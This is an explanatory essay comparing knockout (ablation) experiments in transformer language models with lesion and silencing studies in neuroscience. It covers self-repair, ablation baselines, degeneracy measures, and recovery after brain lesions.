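# What brain lesions and residual networks teach about knockouts in transformers

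## What a knockout experiment measures

A knockout experiment removes or disables one part of a system and records what changes. Neuroscientists call this a lesion in a brain, and machine-learning researchers call it an ablation in an artificial neural network. Both groups use it to work out what a part does. A drop in performance suggests that the part contributed, and unchanged performance suggests that the system did not need it.

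That last conclusion has often been wrong. Neuroscientists found that structurally different parts of a brain can do the same job (they call this degeneracy) and that brains compensate after damage. In 2016, machine-learning researchers deleted single layers from residual networks and saw little harm. Since 2022, others have ablated components of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and found that later components partly compensate. What an unchanged score means therefore depends on how signals travel through the network and on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing part.

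### Inside a transformer

A language model receives a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It then converts the logits into probabilities. Many experiments measure the difference between two logits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", so they subtracted the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name. The task is called indirect object identification, and much later work on ablation reuses it.

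Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. A residual connection adds each component's output to its input, so the network carries a running sum, the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. If $z^l$ is the stream after layer $l$, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of that layer's attention heads and MLP, then

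$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l.$$

After the last layer the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so information can pass any component unchanged, and removing one does not block that information. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that every component of a transformer has such a bypass by construction. Because the final stream is a sum, an experimenter can also split a logit into the amounts that individual components contributed, provided the rescaling factor stays fixed.

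### What goes in the missing part's place

Later components still read from the stream after an ablation, so the experimenter must supply a value for the missing output. Zero ablation supplies zeros, mean ablation supplies the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation supplies its output on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists resample ablation among several names for activation patching.

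Zero is an odd replacement for a component's output because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. Later parts of the network may depend on the component's average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they removed that offset. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, in their case over sentences with three unrelated names. For a head that copies a name, this erases which name it copied but preserves the information that it outputs a name. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so a head with a large constant output can look important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation.

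The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), knocking out the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6% under zero ablation and by 36.3% under mean ablation. Knocking out five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6%, with an equally large spread, and the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 0.2%. Most knockouts of a few heads therefore have almost no effect.

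*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different amounts of the same disturbance. On this account, an experimenter who picks one of these methods also picks the size of the disturbance, without measuring it.

### Direct and total effect

An ablation measures a component's total effect, which is the change in the output when the component is removed and all later components can respond. Its direct effect is what it contributes to the output through its own write to the residual stream, with every other component held fixed. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes the usual way to measure a head's direct effect. The experimenter runs the model normally to the end, then subtracts the head's output from the final sum and adds the replacement, so no later component receives the change.

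In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured a total effect smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation destroys the component's own contribution and may also break whatever depends on it.

A network with two components shows how this can happen. Component A writes 2 units to the output. Component B comes later, reads A's output a, and writes max(0, 2 − a), so it makes up any shortfall below 2 and otherwise writes nothing.

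| Experiment | A writes | B writes | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both in place | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Ablate A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ablate B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ablate A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Ablate A, hold B at its original output | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

A has a direct effect of 2 (the bottom row) and a total effect of 0. The bottom two rows agree only because B writes nothing in the intact network. If B's rule were max(0, 2.5 − A), B would write 0.5 in the intact network. A's direct effect would still be 2, but knocking out both A and B would remove 2.5.

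*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures the gap as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. This difference is self-repair, the compensation that a trained network with fixed weights produces within a single run. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is about 0.3. For component A, self-repair is 0 − (−2) = 2, which is complete repair.

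The table assumes zero ablation. If A writes 2 on every input, its mean is also 2, so mean ablation of A changes nothing and even the measured direct effect is 0.

### Four readings of a null result

Suppose an experimenter ablates one component and the output stays at 2. The component may be irrelevant. Call such a component N; it writes nothing that the output depends on, whatever happens elsewhere. But B looks exactly like N until A is removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They built a network with one irrelevant component and one perfectly dormant backup, which contributes only when another component fails. In the intact network, the two have the same activation, the same influence on the output under tiny changes, and the same ablation effect of zero, so no score that uses only those three measurements can distinguish them.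 The proof covers only perfect dormancy. Real backups may contribute slightly even in the intact network, which could make them detectable.

A null result can also mean that an identical copy of the ablated component remained. Suppose A and its copy, A′, both feed a later component that writes 2 units if it receives a signal from either. Ablating only A or only A′ changes nothing, but ablating both removes the 2 units. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They contrast it with an ADDER gate, in which each part contributes a share of the output and removing a part removes only its share. The residual stream sums what components write to it, so copies that write straight to the output form an ADDER gate, and single ablations detect both. Copies produce a null result only where something downstream saturates.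 Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compared such copies to two stones hitting one bottle at the same moment, but conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated a case in a large language model. Wang and colleagues doubted that training would favour perfectly redundant parts, though they thought redundancy more likely on a narrow task.

Ablating a part may also have no effect because a different part can do the same job. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which drive a component that predicts country names. When a question contains both kinds of term, either neuron is enough, so ablating only one has no visible effect. Ablating both causes the same loss as it would with twin components, but new inputs can distinguish the two cases. On questions with only geographical terms, the geography neuron becomes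 indispensable, whereas a twin would still compensate for its loss on any input.

Finally, a later part may have changed its output, as B does when A is removed. The evidence for this is a direct effect well above the total effect and a visible change downstream. The component behind the OR gate writes the same 2 units before and after the ablation, whereas B goes from 0 to 2. This explanation overlaps with the previous one, because B is also a different part that can do A's job, but B contributed nothing on this input until A was removed. The two null results in the table therefore mean different things, since A was doing all of the work and B was only available to replace it.

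Only joint knockouts reveal B. Knocking out both components has an effect of 2, while knocking out either one alone has an effect of 0. Gong and colleagues call the difference, 2 − 0 − 0 = 2, the interaction between the components. Running more single knockouts does not recover it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single knockouts miss in an idealised case, where the output is a polynomial of degree three in the components. With two components, there are ten possible terms, and changing one component at a time cannot detect the three (30%) that multiply the components together. With five components, 71.4% of the possible terms are undetectable.

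Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the name task well when they knocked out any one of the eleven MLPs after the first layer, but could not do it at all when they knocked out all eleven together. Someone who tested only single knockouts would have dismissed each of the eleven. The joint result shows that the group matters, but not which of the other readings is correct. It is also compatible with each MLP making a modest contribution that simply adds to the rest.

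### When the knockout itself does the damage

A knockout can also err in the opposite direction and do harm by disturbing other parts. Suppose a component N writes 3 units on every input, in a direction that the output ignores, and a later component writes its 2 useful units only when N writes 3. N carries no information about the text, but zero ablation of N removes the 2 useful units. Mean ablation keeps N at 3, so it removes nothing useful. The network needs N in the loose sense that it needs any constant, but N computes nothing for the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zero ablation is the more aggressive method because removing an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers into states they do not normally enter. Rushing and Nanda call the result downstream breakage.

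Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to measure how much of the usual damage comes from this source. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, from spoofing, the harm done when the replacement value gives later components false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that hurts the model least. For the median component on the name task, the damage under this optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They argue that the excess is all spoofing, since the optimal constant reveals no more about the input than the other replacements do. This is a strong reason to distrust large effects from a careless ablation. However, optimal ablation can still produce false nulls.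 In the two-component network, replacing A with any constant up to 2 leaves the output at 2.

Damage can also come from parts that the experimenter did not ablate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as responsible for the name task, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the 26 are working but push towards the wrong name once the 26 are ablated, so they cause part of the 4.75 drop.

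A knockout can also put the network in a state it never enters on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range, and gives synthetic examples in which this activates pathways that play no part in normal operation. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them. But if A never writes less than 2 on real text, B's response to a zero may explain nothing about how the intact network works.

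### Why this matters for circuits

Much research on language models looks for circuits, small sets of components said to produce a particular behaviour, usually by ablating components one at a time and keeping those whose removal hurts performance. This method can miss A because of compensation and B because of dormancy, and it can wrongly include N because of breakage. Wang and colleagues encountered the problem when they knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They therefore required a circuit to be both faithful, meaning that it matches the full model's performance when both are intact, and complete, meaning that it still matches when the same components are knocked out of both. A circuit that includes only one branch of an OR gate is faithful but incomplete. A full test of completeness would knock out every subset of the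 circuit, but their circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested only some of them. The circuit seemed complete when they knocked out random subsets and whole classes of heads, but a greedy search then found subsets whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

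## Degeneracy in the brain: different structures, same function

Psychologists got misleading null results decades before anyone ablated a transformer. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), the American psychologist Karl Lashley described destroying parts of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, in rats. Some rats had learned to run a maze before the operation, which tested whether they still remembered it. Others first entered the maze afterwards, which tested whether they could still learn. Lashley varied the place and size of the lesions, counted each rat's errors, and then examined the brains to measure how much cortex was missing.

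The size of the lesion mattered a great deal, especially on harder mazes, but its location made surprisingly little difference. Lashley drew two principles from this. Mass action holds that performance falls with the amount of cortex destroyed. Equipotentiality holds that any intact part of an area can carry out the functions of the whole area, though perhaps less efficiently. He did not extend this to every brain function, and accepted that rats need one particular region to tell visual patterns apart.

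The data have held up better than the principles. In 1930 the psychologist Walter Hunter objected that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. If each sense has its own patch of cortex, a small lesion would remove one set of cues and a large lesion several, so errors would rise with lesion size even if no patch could do another's work. Later research also found far more specialisation than equipotentiality suggests. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) describes how recordings linked single neurons to the orientation of a line or the frequency of a sound.

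*Degeneracy and natural selection*, from *How Emotions Are Made*, gives a common modern reading of Lashley's work, which is that he found degeneracy but mistook it for evidence that neurons are interchangeable. Hunter's objection fits this reading well. Sight and touch depend on different specialised parts of the cortex, and either sense may be enough to get a rat to the end of a maze.

### Why evolution favours different parts for one job

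In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally called a system degenerate when structurally different elements can perform the same function or yield the same output. Geneticists already used the word for the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter RNA sequences specify only 20 amino acids. Four of them (UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG) specify serine, so a mutation in the last letter doesn't change the protein. Edelman and Gally found the same pattern in immune systems, where different antibodies can bind the same target, and in neural circuits, body movements and communication between animals. They also noted that mice engineered to lack an apparently important gene sometimes looked healthy.

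They argued that natural selection both needs degeneracy and produces it. Selection works on inherited variation, and much of that variation would be fatal if every function depended on a single structure. If several structures can do the same job, one can change while the others keep the organism alive. Selection also acts on what an organism does, whatever the mechanism behind it, so different structures that do a job well enough can all persist.

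The claim that selection needs degeneracy is the weaker half of the argument, because an exact duplicate of a gene also lets one copy mutate safely. But once one copy mutates, the two soon differ, and if they still do the same job, they are degenerate.

*Network, degeneracy and bow tie* uses boats to distinguish degeneracy from redundancy. A boat with two identical engines is redundant, and a boat with sails and oars is degenerate. Either boat can keep moving after losing one means of propulsion, but an empty fuel tank stops both engines, while a lack of wind stops only the sails. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) likewise describes redundant elements as failing together under disturbance and degenerate elements as responding differently from one another.

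One structure can play several roles. *Multistability and metastability* (Kelso, 2012) calls this multifunctionality, the complement of degeneracy. It complicates lesion studies, because an animal may manage one task without a part but need that part for another.

### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman had already proposed a way to put numbers on the distinction in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999). Their measures use entropy, written $H$, which is the uncertainty in a variable. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between some elements $A$ and an output $O$ is

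$$MI(A;O) = H(A) + H(O) - H(A,O),$$

where $H(A,O)$ is the entropy of the two taken together. It is the number of bits that $A$ reveals about $O$.

Mutual information alone does not show which of the two affects the other. Tononi and his co-authors therefore injected random noise into a chosen set of elements and measured how much of it reached the output. The superscript $P$ marks mutual information under this perturbation. Let $X$ be the whole system, with $n$ elements, and let $X_j^k$ be the $j$-th subset containing $k$ of them. Redundancy, as Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, restate it, is

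$$R(X;O) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} MI^P(X_j^1;O) - MI^P(X;O).$$

This adds up what each element tells about the output on its own and subtracts what they tell together. The remainder is information that the sum counted more than once. For degeneracy, Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give the formula

$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\left\langle MI^P(X_j^k;O)\right\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O)\right].$$

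The angle brackets denote an average over all subsets of size $k$. If each element made a separate contribution, an average subset with a third of the elements would account for a third of the total information. Degeneracy is the sum, over all subset sizes, of how much the average subset's information exceeds this proportional share.

A small example has three switches and some lamps. Perturbing a switch means setting it on or off at random while leaving the others unchanged. The table gives the average mutual information, in bits, for subsets of one, two and three switches.

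| Wiring | One | Two | Three | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch flips its own lamp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three flip the same lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One flips lamp P, one flips lamp Q, one flips both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For the mixed wiring in the bottom row, redundancy is 3 × 1 − 2 = 1, and degeneracy is (1 − 2/3) + (2 − 4/3) + (2 − 2) = 1. The same-lamp wiring has the same degeneracy, so with only three switches the total score does not distinguish the two wirings, but the overlap between pairs of switches does. Any two same-lamp switches overlap completely, since together they reveal only the one bit that either reveals alone. In the mixed wiring, no two switches overlap, although the three together do. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* defines degeneracy by this gap between high overlap in the whole and low overlap in small subsets.

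The scores diverge as the system grows. With six switches, two of each type, the mixed wiring scores 3.8 for degeneracy, while six switches on one lamp score 2.5. Tononi and his co-authors found that degeneracy in their simulated neural networks was low when elements acted independently or all acted alike. It was high when elements could affect the output in similar ways but also have independent effects.

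Knocking out one switch gives the same null result for both kinds of overlap. Jamming any one switch in the mixed wiring leaves two that can still produce all four lamp patterns, and the lamp in the same-lamp wiring still goes on and off after any one of its switches is jammed. Jamming two switches distinguishes the wirings, because the mixed one loses half its patterns while the same-lamp one still loses nothing.

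These measures are much harder to use on a real brain. Kocaoglu and Alexander tried the degeneracy measure on simulated gene networks with ten on-off nodes. Cutting connections should have lowered degeneracy, but at first it raised the score. They suspected that the formula counted isolated nodes, whose activity never changed, as nodes with robust output. When they made every node occasionally flip at random, cutting connections lowered the score. Some individual networks still had negative scores when the researchers perturbed only one subset of a given size, and they could not say what a negative score would mean biologically.

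Network size is a more basic obstacle. A network of 100 on-off nodes has about 10³⁰ possible states, and Kocaoglu and Alexander calculate that a simulation would need at least that many steps to visit them all. Lesion researchers would also want to know which elements are redundant, but Albert and colleagues note that the redundancy formula returns a single number that doesn't identify them.

### Two ways to read a word

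Cathy Price and Karl Friston, neuroscientists at University College London, applied the idea of degeneracy to the study of patients. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* (Sajid, Holmes and colleagues, 2021) describes, for example, how someone reading aloud can either recognise a regularly spelled word as a whole or work out its sound from its letters. Either route is enough for "mint", but "yacht" requires whole-word recognition because its spelling is a poor guide to its sound, and an invented word such as "slint" requires the letter-to-sound route.

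Suppose a lesion destroys whole-word recognition. The patient can still read "mint" by sounding it out, so a test made up of regular words finds no deficit. The patient may have relied mainly on the damaged region to read before the injury, so this result doesn't show that the region plays no part in reading. Adding an irregular word such as "yacht" to the test would reveal the deficit, because sounding it out gives the wrong pronunciation.

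In *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, Price and Friston (2002) argued that neither lesion studies nor brain scans of healthy people can identify degenerate systems alone. Lesion studies find systems that are necessary for a task, but when either of two systems is sufficient, neither is necessary. If a scan shows both systems active, researchers still cannot tell whether the task needs both or whether either would be enough. Price and Friston proposed alternating between the methods. For example, researchers could scan a patient who still performs well after a lesion, to see which systems remain active, and then look for patients who have also lost those systems.

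*Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (Noppeney, Friston and Price, 2004) distinguishes several cases that this procedure has to handle. Two systems in one brain may both be active during a task, or one may stay latent, like component B in the earlier two-component network. A function may also depend on one system in one person and a different system in another. Each person would then show a clear deficit after a lesion to the system they relied on, but a study that averaged over people could miss these deficits.

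### One rhythm from different circuits

Degeneracy across individuals appears even in very small circuits. One such circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, one pacemaker neuron, electrically coupled to two others, sets the pace for a single follower neuron of one type and five to eight of another.

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated many versions of this network in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), varying the strengths of the synapses (the connections between neurons) and the electrical properties of the neurons. They looked for versions that produced a realistic rhythm and found that very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, recordings confirmed that real animals also share the rhythm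 despite differences in their underlying circuits.

These networks all have the same wiring diagram and the same types of neuron, but their parts act with different strengths, so they are "structurally different" in a looser sense than sails and oars. These differences still matter for knockouts. If one animal relies heavily on a synapse that is weak in another, removing that synapse could stop the rhythm in the first and barely affect the second, and the average effect would describe neither animal. A circuit built by averaging the settings of several working circuits also may not work.

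### Can degeneracy explain too much?

Degeneracy can make a claim about a region's function impossible to disprove. If a lesion causes a deficit, a researcher can say that the region does the job, and if it causes none, that the region does the job but another region can do it too. Often, though, a lesion causes no measured deficit because the region has nothing to do with the task, the lesion missed most of the region, or the test was too easy to detect a small loss.

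Part of the answer is to measure a node's causal contribution to a network's function separately from the change in that function when the node is removed. Ay and Krakauer drew this distinction in 2006, and a simple lesion study does not make it. A large contribution combined with a small change on removal is positive evidence for a substitute, as is a large direct effect combined with a small total effect in a transformer. The distinction does not detect a latent system, and brain scans measure activity, which is only a rough guide to contribution.

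A claim of degeneracy therefore has to name the substitute and predict what happens when it is lost too. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, build such predictions into a formal theory. Active inference treats perception and action as the updating of beliefs about what causes sensations. If $P(s)$ is the belief about possible causes $s$ before an observation and $Q(s)$ is the belief afterwards, then

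$$\underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(s)\Vert P(s)]}_{\text{redundancy}} = \underbrace{E_Q[-\ln P(s)]}_{\text{cost}} - \underbrace{E_Q[-\ln Q(s)]}_{\text{degeneracy}}.$$

$E_Q$ is an average weighted by the later belief. Degeneracy is the remaining uncertainty about the cause, and redundancy is how much the belief had to change.

Their example is lifting a cup, which either hand can do. If the initial belief is 50:50 between left and right, learning only that someone lifted the cup doesn't change it, so degeneracy is ln 2, or about 0.69, and redundancy is 0. Seeing the right hand do it removes the uncertainty, so degeneracy falls to 0 and redundancy rises to 0.69. These quantities describe beliefs within a model, and "redundancy" here does not refer to identical parts. A high score here does not imply a high score on the 1999 measures.

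The theory is useful for lesion research because it requires a complete model, which researchers can then damage. Sajid, Parr and colleagues modelled how people repeat a heard word, and expected two lesions together to do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In 2021 simulations, Sajid, Holmes and colleagues gave the model a preferred system and a less practised alternative. Completely disconnecting the preferred system brought the alternative into use, but partly damaging both systems did much more lasting harm. Mass action gives no reason to expect this, because it relates harm only to the amount of tissue lost. So far, this is a prediction from a model that repeats five words, and it needs testing in patients.

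A joint lesion that does more harm than the two single lesions combined does not prove degeneracy, because spare capacity can produce the same result. Suppose a task needs 60 units of some resource, the brain has 100, and two regions supply 30 each. Losing either region leaves 70, and performance looks normal. Losing both leaves 40, and the patient fails, even though neither region ever took over from the other. A harder version of the task, needing 80 units, would reveal the effect of either single lesion. If the regions were true substitutes and each could do the harder task alone, performance could still look normal after losing one.

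Researchers need the same care when they compare brains across people. Ozkirli and colleagues describe a study that linked political orientation to grey matter volume in two brain regions. When another team tried to replicate this study and several similar ones, it reproduced almost none of the findings, and the evidence favoured there being no link. Degeneracy is one possible reason, since people may do the same thing with different parts of their brains. Ozkirli and colleagues also list inadequate data and methods, and psychological categories that do not correspond to any single process in the brain.

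Sorting people by strategy can help distinguish these explanations. Studies of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, have found that different regions are active when people use different strategies for the same task. If that kind of degeneracy hides a link between brain and behaviour, the link should reappear when researchers analyse each strategy group separately. If it does not, differences in strategy did not hide it, and one of the other explanations becomes more likely.

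Ozkirli and colleagues also suggest that some mappings may exist but be too complex to find. They imagine an animal with 60 neurons, each on or off, that lifts its right limb for a red patch and its left limb for a green one. Every trial produces a new pattern of activity, so many patterns lead to the same movement. There are 2⁶⁰ possible patterns, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. If decoding the movement requires all 60 neurons at once, they argue, no number of recordings will reveal the rule.

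That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the limb's movement depends on whether the number of active neurons is odd or even. Predicting the movement would require the state of every neuron, but a researcher who suspected such a rule could recover it from a hundred or so recordings with ordinary linear algebra. The argument needs rules that are hard to learn, as the rules behind modern encryption are thought to be, and a large number of patterns does not guarantee that a rule is hard to learn. The single-neuron recordings that Ozkirli and colleagues recount also suggest that early vision does not use so extreme a code, because the activity of one cell carries information about the orientation of a line.

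## What happens after a brain lesion

A patient who can still sound out "mint" after losing whole-word recognition is using a route that already worked before the injury. Other substitutes take hours, days or practice to start working, and in the meantime a lesion can disturb regions it didn't damage. The same lesion can therefore cause a severe deficit after ten minutes but no apparent deficit after ten days. Neuroscientists learned this by comparing permanent lesions with temporary silencing, which uses drugs, cooling or light to switch a region off for between a fraction of a second and several hours.

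### Two routes for moving the eyes

Monkeys and people look from one thing to the next with saccades, fast jumps of both eyes. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can each start a saccade. Both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that drive eye movements, and a small electric current in either one makes the eyes jump.

Schiller, True and Conway (1979) reported in *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements* that monkeys had only subtle deficits after losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but lost control of their saccades after losing both. MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes one of the tests, in which monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board while the researchers tracked where they looked. Removing either structure from both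 sides of the brain had fairly small effects. Monkeys that had lost both structures could no longer direct their eyes at the apple, but they still picked out the pieces and ate them, so they had not lost interest in the food or control of their hands.

The losses also differed in how long they lasted. According to *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex*, monkeys without a frontal eye field at first neglected the opposite side of the visual field and made fewer saccades towards it, but they soon recovered. Monkeys with the double lesion recovered little.

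Two regions that merely share a load can also produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of a task that needs 60 units of some resource. Separate connections to the brainstem make true substitution more likely. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes a direct test, in which researchers silenced the colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then stimulated the frontal eye field. If the two routes were independent, the eyes should have jumped as usual. In about half the cases they did not, and in the other half the saccades landed with abnormal variability.

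Bell and Bultitude reconcile the two results by their timing. The frontal eye field can take over from the colliculus, but only after some reorganisation. Animals need a few days to a few weeks to recover from brain surgery before testing, so lesion studies tend to miss the period when the frontal eye field has not yet taken over. Experiments that use a short-acting anaesthetic test animals only during that period.

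The comparison is not quite fair, because one experiment measured natural looking and the other measured saccades triggered by a current. But silencing the frontal eye field itself has large effects on natural saccades too. In *Reversible inactivation of macaque frontal eye field*, monkeys with lidocaine in part of that region had severe difficulty looking towards the remembered position of a target that had disappeared. Dias and colleagues injected other drugs there and found much larger effects than those that remain long after surgical removal. In people, permanent and temporary knockouts have even had opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude cite work in which patients with frontal eye field damage were worse at inhibiting eye movements, whereas briefly disrupting the region with magnetic pulses made healthy people better at it.

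The delay has two possible explanations. The substitute may need time to get ready, or the sudden silence of the lesioned region may disrupt other regions, which then need time to settle even if nothing substitutes for the lost one. Either process would cause a large deficit that fades.

### Skills that survive a lesion but not silencing

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, looked for the second kind of delay. They temporarily silenced brain areas that earlier lesion studies had found unnecessary for performing a learned skill. They also chose skills that animals cannot practise by accident. An animal recovering from a lesion practises walking and looking all day, but researchers can keep a rat away from the lever it has learned to press.

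Otchy and colleagues studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to earn water. Each rat develops its own precise sequence of paw movements for this task, and rats in an earlier study could still perform the sequence after losing their motor cortex. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, into the motor cortex opposite the preferred paw of five rats. Success rates fell sharply and the paw movements lost their usual form. After later, larger injections, two of the rats made only a few single presses and earned no water.

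Muscimol silenced a far smaller volume than the lesions had removed, so the rats did worse with more of their motor cortex working. One rat performed badly even on the lowest dose, but its skill was intact when the researchers tested it ten days after destroying its motor cortex. Extra activity in the motor cortex also disrupted the sequence. In five other rats, a 50-millisecond pulse of light at the first press was enough, even though the stimulation was too weak to make a resting rat move.

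The researchers found the same discrepancy in zebra finches, where they could trace its cause. A male finch sings a courtship song with a fixed order of syllables. An area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and a smaller area, Nif, sends it excitatory signals. Five birds that had lost Nif on both sides resumed singing two days after surgery and sang much as before. Five birds given muscimol in Nif usually sang within 20 minutes, but they produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of young birds learning to sing, or of adults that have lost HVC. To check whether the drug had caused this by leaking into HVC, the researchers injected the same dose 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song was unaffected.

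Birds do not sing in the first day after such surgery, so nobody had seen the initial effects of a permanent lesion. Otchy and colleagues therefore implanted electrodes in advance, so that they could destroy Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC in a freely moving bird. They analysed the four of eleven birds in which the current had destroyed more than 80% of Nif. Spontaneous activity in HVC fell dramatically at once, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, which means that, if the recovery was exponential, 37% of the drop remained after 3.4 hours and about 5% after ten. The birds began singing again after an average of 1.3 hours, and some of these early songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song had recovered. By the third, HVC's activity during singing differed from its pattern before the lesion by no more than recordings normally drift.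 Across all the birds, larger lesions came with larger changes in HVC (the correlations were close to 0.9 in size), so the changes were probably due to the loss of Nif rather than some general effect of the current.

These four birds sang while they recovered, so practice could have caused their recovery. The birds with lesions on both sides are better evidence that recovery can happen without practice, because their song was already normal when they first sang again. The rats are better evidence too, because they did not touch the lever for days. The timing of HVC's activity also recovered mainly overnight, when the birds were not singing.

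Otchy and colleagues used a simulation to show how HVC could recover by itself. They modelled it as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next, helped by input from Nif. Without that input, many neurons fail to reach the firing threshold, so activity moves along the chain more slowly and often dies out before the end. The model then applies homeostatic regulation, which makes neurons that fire too little easier to excite, and activity speeds up and reaches the end again. As the model predicted, real birds sang more slowly and broke off songs early, and both faults faded over the following days. Lowering the firing threshold, raising the neurons' electrical resistance and strengthening their inputs all had similar effects in the simulation, so it supports homeostasis in general but doesn't identify the mechanism. The researchers could not exclude explanations other than homeostasis,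 but they cited a precedent in crustaceans, whose pyloric rhythm also recovers after the circuit loses some of its inputs.

Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in the song permissive, meaning that HVC needs the activity Nif normally supplies but gets no essential information from it. The silencing experiments alone would have suggested instead that Nif helps to produce the song. Component N in the earlier example was also permissive, since a later component worked only while N supplied its constant 3 units. An instructive area, by contrast, contributes information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. The permissive label applies to one behaviour at a time. Young finches need Nif's signals to learn a song by imitation, and rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever sequence.

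Damage to one part of the brain can cause a temporary loss of function in another, which neurologists have long called diaschisis. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, Moreau-Debord, Serrano and colleagues (2021) used an injection to silence the hand area of the motor cortex on one side in two monkeys, and tracked individual neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres. Within about half an hour, many neurons had changed their firing, in a wide variety of ways and during movements of either arm. This reorganization is not evidence of compensation, since the monkeys' hand control was getting worse at the time, and three hours after the injection they could not do the task with the affected hand at all. A change in the remaining parts counts as compensation only if it offsets some of the loss, and recordings of activity alone do not establish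 that.

Permanent lesions can also overstate a region's role, and then the error does not fade. Bell and Bultitude recount how Mortimer Mishkin removed the amygdala or the hippocampus, two structures deep in the temporal lobe, from monkeys trained to recognise objects. Removing either one caused mild deficits and removing both caused a large one, as with the two eye-movement structures. But the surgery had to damage the neighbouring cortex to reach them. Later lesions to that cortex alone caused similar memory deficits. Toxins that destroyed the amygdala and hippocampus but spared the nearby cortex and nerve fibres caused none, which showed that the task did not depend on the two structures after all.

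### A decision bias that fades within a session

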